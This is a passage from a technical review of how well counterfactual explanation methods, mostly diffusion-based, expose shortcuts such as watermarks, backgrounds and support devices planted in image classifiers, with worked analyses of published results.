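The watermark edit also shows that opacity is the property that matters, which is the advantage counterfactuals are supposed to have over saliency maps. Delzer and Bender's heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, clearly highlight the watermark. They also give some indication of its role, because a bold mark counts towards "smiling" and, on a serious face, against "not smiling". Someone who compared several heatmaps could work out that boldness matters. But when Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to group similar heatmaps automatically, they could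 not satisfactorily separate bold from faint watermarks in this version of the dataset.

The example shows that SCE can recover a shortcut based on opacity, but one pair of images can't show how often it does so. Opacity may also be an easy case, because every photograph has a watermark and the diffusion model only has to make it stronger or weaker. For a shortcut based on presence, the model has to add or remove a whole tag.

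The diffusion model learned from the same biased photographs as the classifier, so it might darken a watermark whenever it adds a smile. That can't fully explain the example, though, because the watermark changed without a smile appearing.

### Watermarks in ImageNet

Counterfactuals have also exposed a watermark that nobody planted. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found it in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not use a diffusion model. Starting from a photograph x₀, they searched for the image x that

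maximises log p(k | x), subject to (Σ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ ε,

where p(k | x) is the classifier's probability for the target class k, the sum runs over all pixel values, and ε limits the total change. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5, the edits tended to spread over the whole picture, and with an exponent of 1 they left isolated pixels in extreme colours.

Nothing in this formula keeps the image realistic, so the method needs a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise. The output of such a classifier changes a lot only when the image changes visibly. The method's advantage is that it uses no generator that could add or remove marks by itself.

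When the target class was "granny smith", a green apple, shapes resembling text kept appearing in the counterfactuals. Almost none of the training images for that class contain text, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. They found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training images, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added only the iStockphoto watermark to a photograph of a bell pepper, the classifier's prediction changed from "bell pepper" with 95% confidence to "granny smith" with 65% confidence.

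To check that this was more than one odd case, they added the watermark to all their test images and ran three classifiers on them. Precision here is the share of images labelled "granny smith" that really show one:

| Classifier | Overall accuracy, before and after | Precision for "granny smith", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Audited robust network | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% |
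| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% |

The loss of overall accuracy is weak evidence, because the watermark contains lines that resemble bows, safety pins and reels, and would confuse a classifier that had never seen it. But nothing in it looks like an apple, so the drop in precision suggests that the classifiers learned the association from their training images. This drop also occurs in two networks without special training against adversarial noise, so the finding isn't limited to the network that produced the counterfactuals. EfficientNet-B7 had also learned from a much larger private collection, which Boreiko and colleagues suspect has the same bias.

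The effect is smaller than the precision figures make it look. The precision and recall that Boreiko and colleagues report are consistent with a test set containing 30 granny smiths. In that case, adding the watermark raised the number of other images mislabelled "granny smith" from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. The test covered 1,000 classes, so these are a tiny share of the images, and the bell pepper image was unusually susceptible. The watermark is a real but weak shortcut, and it is impressive that the counterfactuals exposed it when only 4% of the training images for the class had the iStockphoto mark. Retraining a network without those 53 images and adding the watermark again would test the explanation more directly.

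A saliency map can only highlight what is already in an image, but a counterfactual can add a missing cue, such as the watermark that was absent from the original photograph of the bell pepper. Boreiko and colleagues make the same point with a picture of a coral reef. When they edited it towards "white shark", bars appeared instead of a shark, because many training photographs of white sharks show parts of a diver's cage.

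Diffusion models can expose accidental cues in ImageNet too. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to show that one classifier associates sand with fiddler crabs and dry grass with prairie chickens. They raised or lowered the activation of single neurons that earlier researchers had marked as suspicious, so they were checking suspected shortcuts more than searching blindly for new ones. Their ordinary counterfactuals penalise changes outside the main object, which would discourage the search from adding a watermark in a corner. For the neuron edits, they instead protected the object and let the background change. An audit for pasted marks would also need that setting.

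## Colours and backgrounds, including coloured MNIST and Waterbirds

A watermark covers a small part of a photograph, so an edit can remove it and leave nearly every other pixel unchanged. Backgrounds and colours are harder to change because an edit has to shift hundreds or thousands of pixels in the same direction to turn a dark background light or a red digit green, and most counterfactual methods deliberately discourage large edits.

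The best evidence that diffusion counterfactuals can or can't reveal colour and background shortcuts comes from Square, a synthetic dataset of small squares on plain backgrounds. Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds are better known, but there seems to be no published audit of either with diffusion counterfactuals. Researchers have audited both with other kinds of edit, but those results can't replace a test with diffusion models.

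### The cost of a large edit

Distance penalties usually add up the changes in individual pixels. Suppose an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shows a square of 8 by 8 pixels. Changing the square's brightness by 0.3 alters 64 pixels, which adds up to 19.2. Changing the background by the same amount alters the other 4,032 pixels and adds up to 1,209.6, or 63 times as much, although a viewer would call each edit one change. If the penalty is the square root of the summed squares instead, the two penalties are 2.4 and 19.0, so the background edit's is still about eight times as large.

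Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, omit distance scores from their evaluation for a related reason. They argue that rewarding closeness favours edits that spread many small changes over the image and give the viewer no information. In the example, changing every pixel by 0.02 would give a distance score of 81.9, about a fifteenth of the score for the background edit.

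The masks in FastDiME and ACE can add to the difficulty, because they could undo a background edit that is still faint.

However, a penalty cannot change what flips the label. If a classifier relies only on the background, no change to the square will flip it, however small the penalty for that change. The search then has to edit the background despite the penalty or use adversarial noise, and the attempt fails if it can do neither. An auditor would at least notice a low flip rate. The penalty is more misleading when the classifier uses both features, because changing the square may then be enough to flip the label. The search will make that edit because its penalty is smaller, and the auditor may never see the background change.

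### Recovery on Square

In Square, the correct label depends on the brightness of the small square, and the brightness of the background is the planted cue. Bender and colleagues made the background the larger feature so that they could test whether counterfactual methods favour small ones. They suggest that sparsity constraints may cause such a preference. Their results for a ResNet-18 were as follows (all values in per cent):

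| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Robust flips, share of all attempts | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 3 | 36.7 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 9 | 7.4 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 96 | 103.9 |

The dominant rate here refers to the background. It is a ratio, but because the background cannot dominate on more than 100% of the images, it also gives an upper limit on how often the edits changed the background. That limit is 36.7% of the flips for ACE (about 1% of all attempts), just under 2% of attempts for FastDiME, and zero for DiME. An auditor using any of these three methods would almost never have seen the background change.

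SCE flipped the classifier's prediction on every image, and nearly all of these flips held on the second network. In a later version of the experiment, Bender, Kunz and colleagues plotted the classifier's decision boundary exactly, which they could do because they can sample the whole Square dataset. The classifier relied almost entirely on the background. If the same was true in the first experiment, SCE's edits changed the background in nearly every flip.

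The oracle on Square reads four features: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. SCE's sparsity score of 95.4% means that three of these changed, on average, by less than 5% as much as the one that changed most. If the edits had changed both brightnesses equally and left the position alone, the score would have been about 67%. So the typical edit was probably a false counterfactual that exposed the shortcut directly, by turning a dark background light, or a light one dark, and leaving the square the same.

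Bender and colleagues did not audit a control classifier, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A diffusion model that had learned the planted correlation would tend to change both brightnesses together. SCE's edits mostly did not change them together, so the generator alone is less likely to have produced the recovery. These edits do not show what SCE would do with a classifier that relies on the square.

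### Why smoothing mattered

Without its smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of the images, close to ACE's 3.4%. ACE probably fails for the same reason. Bender and colleagues say the other methods get stuck on plateaus or in local minima of the classifier's score.

The classifier's score is likely to plateau when the cue is a large uniform area. A network that separates dark backgrounds from light ones may give almost the same score to every dark background. Making the background slightly lighter then barely changes the score, and the gradient mostly reflects local irregularities in the network. It can point in different directions for neighbouring pixels, so a step along it produces speckle instead of a uniformly lighter background. The diffusion model then removes the speckle as noise, which returns the search to its starting point.

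The surrogate network in SCE can avoid this because its training includes blends of two images. Blending a dark background with a light one gives a grey background, and the surrogate learns an intermediate score for it. The score then changes gradually from dark to light, so the search can follow it. Bender and colleagues don't test the effect of the blends separately from the surrogate's other features.

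With smooth gradients but no diffusion model, only about 20% of SCE's attempts ended in a robust flip, and the dominant rate fell by almost half. On Square, the diffusion model therefore helps with recovery as well as realism, perhaps because it turns uneven changes into plain backgrounds like those it was trained on.

Forced diversity mattered less than in the watermark example from Delzer and Bender, because the edits usually changed the background even without it.

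### Did closeness penalties cause the failures?

In their ablation, Bender and colleagues removed SCE's parts one at a time. The dominant rate fell to a quarter of its value when SCE lost its penalty on pixel changes and its resetting of regions. This gives little support to the idea that closeness penalties were the main obstacle, because removing them should then have made the background easier to recover.

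The likely reason is that, without the resets, the edits changed the square along with the background, as one would expect from a diffusion model that had learned their correlation. The sparsity score fell to 61.7%, close to the 67% that would result if both brightnesses changed equally. With the resets, SCE could restore the square and keep the background edit that the flip required. A mask can therefore help recover a large cue if it allows a large region to change.

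Comparing the methods doesn't support the idea either. DiME, which has a distance term but no mask, never changed the background, while ACE, which has both a penalty and a mask, has the higher dominant rate. This isn't strong evidence, because ACE's rate comes from very few flips and the methods differ in many other ways. The ablation also can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the resets, so the penalty might do harm that the resets more than offset.

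A better test would vary the weight of the penalty within one method, and vary the size of the square while keeping the classifier's reliance on the background the same. It should include a classifier that uses both features, because a penalty is most likely to hide the larger feature in that case. On Square, where the classifier uses little besides the background, the failure to find a usable gradient seems to have mattered more than the penalty on the edit.

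### A rerun with four random seeds

Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the comparison on Square with four random seeds per method. The background matched the label in 98% of their training images, and they used the published default settings for the older methods. They made two counterfactuals per image, took the one to which the classifier gave the more confident new label, and counted the image as a success if that edit also flipped a second network. The values are means and standard deviations over the seeds, in per cent:

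| Method | Images with a robust flip | Unbiasedness |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 ± 5.2 | 55.3 ± 43.6 |
| DiME | 8.0 ± 6.7 | 31.6 ± 31.7 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 ± 6.4 | 96.5 ± 2.8 |
| SCE | 92.1 ± 5.0 | 81.5 ± 6.2 |

Unbiasedness is a corrected form of the dominant rate. Let r be the share of counterfactuals in which the dominant feature changes at least as much as its competitor, divided by the share of images on which the classifier follows the dominant feature when the two disagree. Then

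unbiasedness = exp(−|ln r|),

which equals r when r is below 1 and 1/r when it is above. Overshooting now lowers the score as much as undershooting does, so values of 0.8 and 1.25 for r both give 80%. SCE's score of 81.5% probably comes from undershooting, because a classifier that relies almost entirely on the background leaves little room for the opposite error. If so, the square changed more than the background in roughly a fifth of SCE's flips.

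The rerun confirms the large gap in robust flips between SCE and the three older methods. It also shows that the other scores become unreliable when a method rarely succeeds. FastDiME's unbiasedness has a standard deviation of 43.6 points, so it must have been close to 0% for some seeds and close to 100% for others. The dominant rates of ACE, DiME and FastDiME in the first experiment may have been just as unstable.

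Even SCE's success rate depends on the setup. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an earlier version of the same project, reports a rate of only 36.0% for SCE on Square, although SCE was still the best method. That rate is an average over individual counterfactuals. Counting the better of two attempts instead could at most double it, to 72%, so some other part of the setup must also have changed. Bender is an author of all three studies and helped to develop both SCE and DiDAE.

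DiDAE edits an image's representation inside a frozen network and uses a diffusion model to turn the edited representation back into an image. Its result on Square is weaker evidence than SCE's that a method can discover a shortcut unaided. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained the frozen network to predict the two brightnesses and the square's two coordinates, then aligned the edit directions with these four features. DiDAE therefore had background brightness as one of four ready-made candidates, while SCE had to find it through the classifier's gradient.

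### Coloured digits

SCE's success on Square may not carry over to other colour cues. Bender, Kunz and colleagues call Square the ideal setting for a method that uses masks, because the square and its background occupy separate pixels. They say SCE's mechanisms for sparse and diverse edits do not work when features overlap. Colour and shape overlap in the coloured MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues.

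A closeness penalty could be a serious problem there. Suppose a green 3 covers 150 pixels. Turning it red changes two colour channels by 1 in each pixel, for a total change of 300. Closing it into an 8 with 30 more green pixels gives a total change of only 30. If the classifier uses colour and shape together, the penalty favours changing the shape even when colour has more influence.

The diffusion model would also have to generate a combination that is rare in its training images. If 99% of the low digits in those images are green, the model may be more likely to turn a green 3 into a red 8 than into a red 3, and that edit would not separate colour from shape. An experimenter could score the test by measuring the colour of the strokes directly and using a network trained on greyscale digits to classify the shape.

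Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, audited a network on coloured digits, but they recoloured the images with a fixed rule instead of a diffusion model. To plant the shortcut, they coloured the background instead of the strokes and gave each of the ten digits its own colour, with no exceptions. A simple network reached almost 100% accuracy within a few epochs, but the test images had the same colours as the training images, so this accuracy does not show what the network had learned.

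Their audit treats the most common pixel value in an image as the background, changes all pixels of that value to the colour of the next digit's class, and checks whether the network's label changes. In general, their method divides each image into labelled segments, edits one segment at a time, and counts

CoF(l) = number of segments with label l whose edit changes the predicted class.

For coloured MNIST, the resulting table shows "background" at 100% for each of the ten digits. This is less informative than it looks, because Hinns and Martens edited only the background. They also don't say what the percentages in this table are shares of. If they are shares of all the counterfactuals found, as in some of their other tables, one successful edit per digit would be enough for 100%. If they are shares of images, recolouring changed the predicted label of every image.

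The network almost certainly used the colour. The digit keeps its shape when the background changes, and Hinns and Martens report a distinct pattern in their examples, presumably because the network gave each image the label that belonged to its new colour. But they knew what the cue was and chose the segment and the edit themselves. Much like the background swaps of Wang and Lu, the experiment confirms that the network uses the planted cue, but it can't show whether a search guided by the classifier would have found it.

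Hinns and Martens also use this dataset to argue against saliency maps. They expect a heatmap would show that the network relies on the background, but not that it relies on the background's colour. They did not test this by making heatmaps for this network.

The argument is sound in general, but this dataset is a fairly mild case. The background is one plain colour, so a person who saw it highlighted would probably think of colour first. But the digit's shape could also explain the highlighting, because the edge of the background is the outline of the digit. For example, if a network recognised a 0 by the empty space inside the digit, the heatmap would highlight the background too.

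### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds results come from Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*. Their generator is a VQ-GAN, which is an autoencoder and not a diffusion model. It encodes an image as a list of numbers z and decodes those numbers back into an image. To make a counterfactual for a classifier f, they move the code against the classifier's gradient,

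z′ = z − λ · ∂f/∂z,

and decode the result. They adjust λ in steps until the classifier's output, which lies between 0 and 1, has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.

They then give the original reconstruction and the counterfactual to a second classifier, which they trained to recognise water backgrounds, and compute

relative change = change in the water classifier's output / change in the waterbird classifier's output.

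A value of 1 means that both outputs fall by the same amount, and 0 means that the water classifier's output does not change. They repeated this with a classifier for land backgrounds. They compared an ordinary model with two models trained using methods meant to reduce reliance on the background. One used GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the error on the worst group. The other used Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with more weight on the images misclassified in the first round.

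| Model | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen waterbird higher than a randomly chosen landbird. Cohen and colleagues computed it on images whose background contradicts the bird. Across the three models, AUC falls as relative change rises, so relative change seems to track reliance on the background. However, this is only three models, and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

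A relative change of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the decision comes from the background, as Cohen and colleagues' check on faces shows. They gave a smile classifier a known shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to its output. For one photograph, the relative change of the arched-eyebrows classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The measure clearly detected the shortcut, but its value was far above the weight of 0.3.

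There is also no value for a model that ignores the background. The GroupDRO model still has a value of 0.25, and some of this may come from the background classifiers, which were trained on Waterbirds images. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. If Cohen and colleagues used that set, the water classifier may have learned to respond to the bird as well as the scenery. A counterfactual that made a duck look less like a duck would then lower the water score even if the lake stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of error as a general limitation of their method. The 0.10 difference between the ordinary and GroupDRO models is therefore better evidence than either value alone.

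The measure also does not show whether a person could see the shortcut, because the water classifier might respond to changes too faint to notice. Cohen and colleagues say that their VQ-GAN, trained on a broad collection of photographs, does not easily change the relevant features, and that a generator better at drawing birds would make the counterfactuals easier to interpret. When they magnified the head of one bird, they noticed a smaller nostril in the GroupDRO model's counterfactual and suggested that the model may associate large nostrils with waterbirds. That observation comes from a single picture and concerns the bird rather than the background.

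These results show that counterfactuals from another generator contain some information about a planted background, but not that diffusion counterfactuals would visibly change the background. Waterbirds is not among the six datasets that Bender, Kunz and colleagues used in their 2026 study.

Experimenters could audit a classifier with a diffusion model by first swapping the backgrounds, as Wang and Lu did, to find the images where the background determines the prediction. They could then check whether the diffusion edits change the background on those images. Because the training set contains so few waterbirds on land, a diffusion model trained on it might replace the bird whenever it replaced the lake. In the version where every background matches the bird, the model would never have seen a bird on a mismatched background, which is what changing only the background would produce.

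### Diffusion edits of other photographic backgrounds

Diffusion models can replace a large background when someone specifies what to replace. Hinns and Martens used one network to find areas of river or sea in ImageNet photographs of rowing boats, then had Stable Diffusion fill those areas with grass. This changed the label an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned in 68.8% of cases for rivers and 71.5% for the sea.

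This suggests that the network relies on water to recognise rowing boats, but the percentages probably overstate how much. In one example, the diffusion model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text on top of the grass. Replacing the water with different water would have shown how many labels change because of such faults, but Hinns and Martens did not do this. As with the coloured digits, they chose the background and its replacement themselves.

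Bender, Kunz and colleagues came closer to an unaided search with photographs of lizards and crocodiles, where the background was the cue. Their generator is closely related to diffusion models. Some of its edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass, left the lizard unchanged, and flipped the label. The researchers chose the printed examples by eye, so the examples show that such edits can work but not how often they do.

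They also found that edits of ImageNet photographs often rearranged the whole scene instead of changing one part of it. They suspect this happens because photographs differ so much that a small change in the representation may not lead to another realistic picture, whereas the images in Square all resemble one another. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, a lake would be much harder to replace cleanly than a plain grey background.

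## Shortcuts planted by selecting real images

Experimenters can also plant a cue without altering any photograph. They take a collection in which two attributes vary separately, and choose the training images so that the attributes coincide. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, did this with chest X-rays. The task was to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the presence of support devices. Their training set had the following composition:

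| | Pleural effusion | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Support device visible | 6,653 | 665 |
| No support device | 665 | 6,653 |

A classifier that looked only for a device would be right on 91% of these images.

Shortcuts planted by selecting real images resemble accidental shortcuts more closely than pasted tags do. Support devices vary in type, size and position between patients, whereas a pasted tag looks much the same in every image. The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals picked up its shortcut from a selection of this kind.

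Using real images makes the test harder to score because there is no copy of each image without the cue, and usually no mask marking the cue's pixels. The experimenter therefore needs an oracle to judge what an edit changed. Selection also brings in attributes that the experimenter didn't choose. If every man in the training set smiles and no woman does, then beards are also correlated with smiling, and lipstick with not smiling. The classifier may rely on lipstick alone, and an edit that removes only the lipstick would expose this without changing the person's apparent gender.

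### Smiling and gender

The usual face test ties smiling to gender. Jeanneret and colleagues, who cite Singla and colleagues' *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* as an example, describe a version in which all the men in the training set smile and none of the women do. The experimenter trains a smile classifier on these photographs, makes counterfactuals for it, and checks whether the person's gender changes along with the smile.

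If the oracle registers a change of gender when an edit changes the smile, there are three possible causes. The classifier may use gender, in which case the edit has exposed a shortcut. The generator may have learned that smiling and gender go together, so that it makes a face more feminine whenever it removes a smile. Or the oracle may link the two and register a change of gender when only the mouth has closed.

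A control classifier, trained on photographs in which men and women smile equally often, helps separate these causes. If its counterfactuals change gender as often as the audited classifier's, the generator or the oracle is probably responsible. But subtracting the control's rate from the audited classifier's rate is fair only if the edits change the mouth about equally often for both classifiers. A classifier that relies on gender may produce fewer mouth edits, which would give a biased oracle fewer chances to mistake a mouth edit for a change of gender. The subtraction would then understate recovery. Experimenters should therefore also compare the oracle's accuracy on smiling women, serious women, smiling men and serious men.

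Whether the classifier uses gender at all needs a separate check, on photographs of smiling women and serious men.

Jeanneret and colleagues object that the test is too extreme to show much about real data. It assumes that exactly two attributes are perfectly correlated and that all others are independent. In CelebA, many attributes correlate with smiling to different degrees. These correlations also undermine the oracle, because a network trained on CelebA to recognise attributes may have learned them.

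The correlations cause problems for another common score, the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC), which comes from DiVE, a 2021 counterfactual method based on an autoencoder. An oracle predicts 40 attributes before and after the edit, and a low count of changes is meant to be good. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that a method that exposed every shortcut would change many attributes and score poorly, while a method that could edit only the mouth would score well.

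### Correlation difference

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a replacement, the correlation difference (CD). Let q be the attribute that the counterfactual is meant to change, such as smiling, and let a be any attribute. For each successful counterfactual x′ of an image x, they compute

δₐ = Oₐ(x′) − Oₐ(x),

where Oₐ is 1 if the oracle detects attribute a and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 if the edit added the attribute, −1 if it removed it, and 0 if nothing changed. They then calculate the correlation between δ for smiling and δ for attribute a over all the counterfactuals. If c′ₐ is this correlation and cₐ is the correlation between the two attributes' labels in the dataset,

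CD = Σₐ |cₐ − c′ₐ|.

A low value means that attributes change together in the edits about as strongly as they occur together in the dataset.

In an example with invented numbers, there are eight faces. The edits remove the smile from four of them and add one to the other four. The only other attributes are raised cheeks, which have a correlation of 0.5 with smiling in the dataset, and glasses, which have a correlation of zero. No edit changes the glasses, so they add nothing to the sum. Three methods differ in how often they change the cheeks along with the smile:

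| Edits that also change the cheeks | Correlation in the edits | MNAC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 of 8, one in each direction | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| All 8 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

The correlation is undefined for an attribute that never changes, but is taken as zero in this example. The method that edits only the mouth scores better on MNAC, whereas the one that changes the cheeks in a quarter of its edits scores better on CD. In a balanced set like this one, if an attribute changes in the same direction as the smile in a share s of the edits and otherwise stays the same, the correlation is √s. An attribute whose true correlation is 0.2 therefore gets a perfect score if it changes in only 4% of the edits, so someone looking through 25 pairs of pictures would see it change about once.

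A more serious problem for measuring recovery is that CD compares the edits with the dataset and doesn't include how much the classifier actually relies on an attribute. If the classifier in the example uses only the mouth, the method that leaves the cheeks unchanged describes it correctly but gets a worse CD than the method that sometimes changes them. A generator that has learned the dataset's correlations can get a good score whichever classifier guides it. So although CD doesn't favor small edits as MNAC does, it can't distinguish a shortcut in the classifier from a correlation in the generator. If the oracle links the attributes, its errors also affect the score.

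On CelebA's smile attribute, Jeanneret and colleagues report similar CDs for DiME (2.30) and DiVE (2.36), after raising DiVE's flip rate from 44.6% to 92.0% by giving it more optimisation steps. If the sum covers all 40 attributes, the average error is about 0.06 per attribute for both methods. The MNAC values are further apart, at 3.72 for DiME and 4.63 for DiVE. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that MNAC misleadingly suggests DiME is superior. A useful comparison would be the CD of a method that changes only the smile, which equals the sum of the absolute correlations in the dataset.

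### Changing a suspected cue and measuring the prediction

An experimenter who already suspects a particular cue can test it more directly by editing the cue and measuring how the diagnosis changes, rather than searching for an edit that flips the diagnosis. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* introduced FastDiME partly to test suspected cues this way.

The researchers trained a separate network to detect the cue, for example a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. This detector, rather than the diagnosis classifier, guided the diffusion model. FastDiME removed the pacemaker from X-rays that had one and added one to those that didn't. The researchers then gave the original and edited versions of each X-ray to the diagnosis classifier.

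To test the procedure, they trained classifiers on three selections of images. The cue was present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the positive label, and the last selection was balanced, so its classifier serves as a control. They made the edits on a balanced test set and recorded the average absolute change in the classifier's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Label | Cue | 100% selection | 75% selection | 50% selection |
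|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marking | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the strength of the planted correlation for all four cues. The classifiers' performance confirms that they had learned the cues. For pacemakers, the classifier trained on the 100% selection had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same correlation and 0.58 on balanced ones, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The classifier trained on the balanced selection had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, respectively.

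The test needs a control because the prediction moved by 0.12 on average even when pacemakers had not predicted the label in training (last column). This may be because any edit disturbs the classifier a little. For the ruler markings, the results for the 75% and balanced selections are barely distinguishable.

The signed changes are more informative because random disturbances cancel out in the average. In the 100% selection, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced selection, neither edit changed the average probability by more than 0.02. The balanced result also indicates that the diffusion model was not shrinking the heart when it removed the pacemaker, since a classifier trained on balanced data should respond to a smaller heart.

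The researchers warn that a biased generator could change the disease along with the cue. To reduce this risk, they trained the medical cue detectors only on images of patients with the disease, so that a detector could not use signs of the disease to recognise the cue. They also confined each edit to a small region. The results on faces suggest that some side effects remained. In the balanced selection, adding a smile and removing one shifted the age prediction in the same direction, by 0.04 and 0.09 respectively. If the classifier had been responding to the smile itself, the two edits should have had opposite effects.

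The sizes of the changes are not comparable between cues. In a separate test of the edits, FastDiME changed the detector's output by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, but only 0.37 for ruler markings and 0.22 for chest drains. Many drains probably remained at least partly visible, so the small effect of chest drains in the table may come from weak edits as well as weak reliance on the cue.

If two cues always occur together, an ordinary accuracy comparison cannot show which one a classifier uses. The researchers give the example of pacemakers that appear mostly in X-rays with text markers. Removing only the pacemaker would separate the two cues. The procedure also needs no diagnoses for the new images, because it compares the classifier's predictions with each other rather than with the correct diagnoses.

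The procedure cannot discover a cue. Someone must first suspect pacemakers and label enough X-rays to train a detector. If the classifier relied on the text markers instead, the pacemaker edits would have little effect, and the auditor would learn only that the classifier did not rely on pacemakers. The procedure is better suited to confirming that a classifier uses a planted cue than to testing whether counterfactuals reveal one. It is similar to Wang and Lu's background swaps for birds, but does not require an outline of the object.

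### Steering edits away from a known artefact

DeCoDEx also uses a detector, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Fathi and colleagues wanted counterfactuals that show signs of disease even when the classifier relies on an artefact. They added a detector term to DiME's loss, which gives

L = λ₁ · L(class) + λ₂ · L(detector) + λ₃ · L(similarity).

The new term penalises edits that add or remove the artefact. When the classifier's gradient points towards erasing a support device, the detector's gradient opposes that change.

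For an audit, the comparison runs without the detector are more interesting, because they show what the classifier alone leads the diffusion model to change. Fathi and colleagues made these edits for the classifier trained on support devices and for a second one with a painted cue, a black dot in the centre of the X-ray. They used the detector to check whether the cue had changed:

| Cue | Edits | Flip rate | Cue changed, according to the detector |
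|---|---|---|---|
| Black dot | Without detector guidance | 89.75% | 74.25% |
| Black dot | With detector guidance | 100% | 2.25% |
| Support device | Without detector guidance | 97% | 23.75% |
| Support device | With detector guidance | 89% | 1% |

All these shares are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which would fit 400 attempts in each row. If so, the unguided edits changed the dot in 297 attempts and failed to flip the label in 41, so the dot changed in between 71% and 83% of the successful flips. In one printed example, the edit turned a healthy patient into a sick one by adding dots. These results are fairly strong evidence that the edits recovered the planted shortcut, although there was no control classifier to show how often the diffusion model would add or remove dots anyway.

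Support devices changed much less often than dots, probably in part because the classifier relied on them less. The classifier trained with dots recognised 97% of effusions with a dot and 2.2% of those without one, so it had learned almost nothing else. The classifier trained with devices recognised 92.7% of effusions with a device and 75.2% of those without one. Changing signs of the disease could often flip its prediction, so a counterfactual that left the device alone may have correctly described how it decided. But devices are also harder to erase than a dot that is always in the same place, so some of the 76% of counterfactuals that left the device alone may have missed the shortcut. Editing the devices directly, as in the FastDiME test, would show on which images they determine the prediction.

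The device detector is also less reliable than the dot detector. Its accuracy on real X-rays was between 79.2% and 91.8%, depending on the group, while the dot detector was almost perfect. A faint change near a tube could alter the device detector's output without making the tube disappear.

The rates for the guided edits are weaker evidence because the same detector guided and scored them. An edit can produce the desired output from a network just by adding faint noise, so a detector with different weights should have scored the edits. The guided edits also flipped every label in the dot dataset, which is surprising because the classifier had learned so little besides the dot. Some of these flips could be adversarial.

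Retraining a classifier with counterfactuals partly tests whether they contain real signs of disease. When Fathi and colleagues added 200 guided counterfactuals to the dot dataset, accuracy rose from 8% to 53.1% on healthy patients with a dot and from 2.2% to 12.1% on effusions without a dot. With unguided counterfactuals, these accuracies were 16.6% and 0%. The guided edits therefore seem to contain some real signs of disease, although the test set had only 49 healthy patients with a dot. On the device dataset, the guided edits improved the two corresponding accuracies by only about one percentage point.

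A guided counterfactual deliberately leaves out the known artefact and shows what else can flip the label, so it does not show what the classifier mainly uses. It could help an auditor who has found one shortcut and wants to look for others. Fathi and colleagues note that if an image contains several artefacts, the detector may block only some of them.

### Hospital and tumour status

Bender and colleagues made the clearest attempt to discover a cue planted by selecting medical images, without using a detector for that cue. Using tissue images from Camelyon17, they made the hospital a cue by taking all the malignant samples from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The tumour classifier, a ResNet-18, guided the search for counterfactuals, through a surrogate in SCE's case. An unbiased oracle measured how much each edit changed the tissue type and the hospital.

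The last column of the next table is the flip rate times the dominant rate, which is an upper limit on how often the edits changed the designated feature.

| Method | Flip rate | Robust flips, share of all attempts | Dominant rate | Designated feature changed, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 16.5% | 12.8% | at most 7% |
| DiME | 93.0% | 41.5% | 2.1% | at most 2% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 46.5% | 64.5% | at most 50% |
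| SCE | 53.0% | 53.0% | 64.8% | at most 34% |

The designated feature is probably the hospital. Bender and colleagues again do not name it, but they give a large feature as their example of a dominant one, and staining differences between hospitals can affect the whole image. If the feature is the hospital, an auditor using DiME would almost never have seen it change, even though DiME flipped more labels than any other method.

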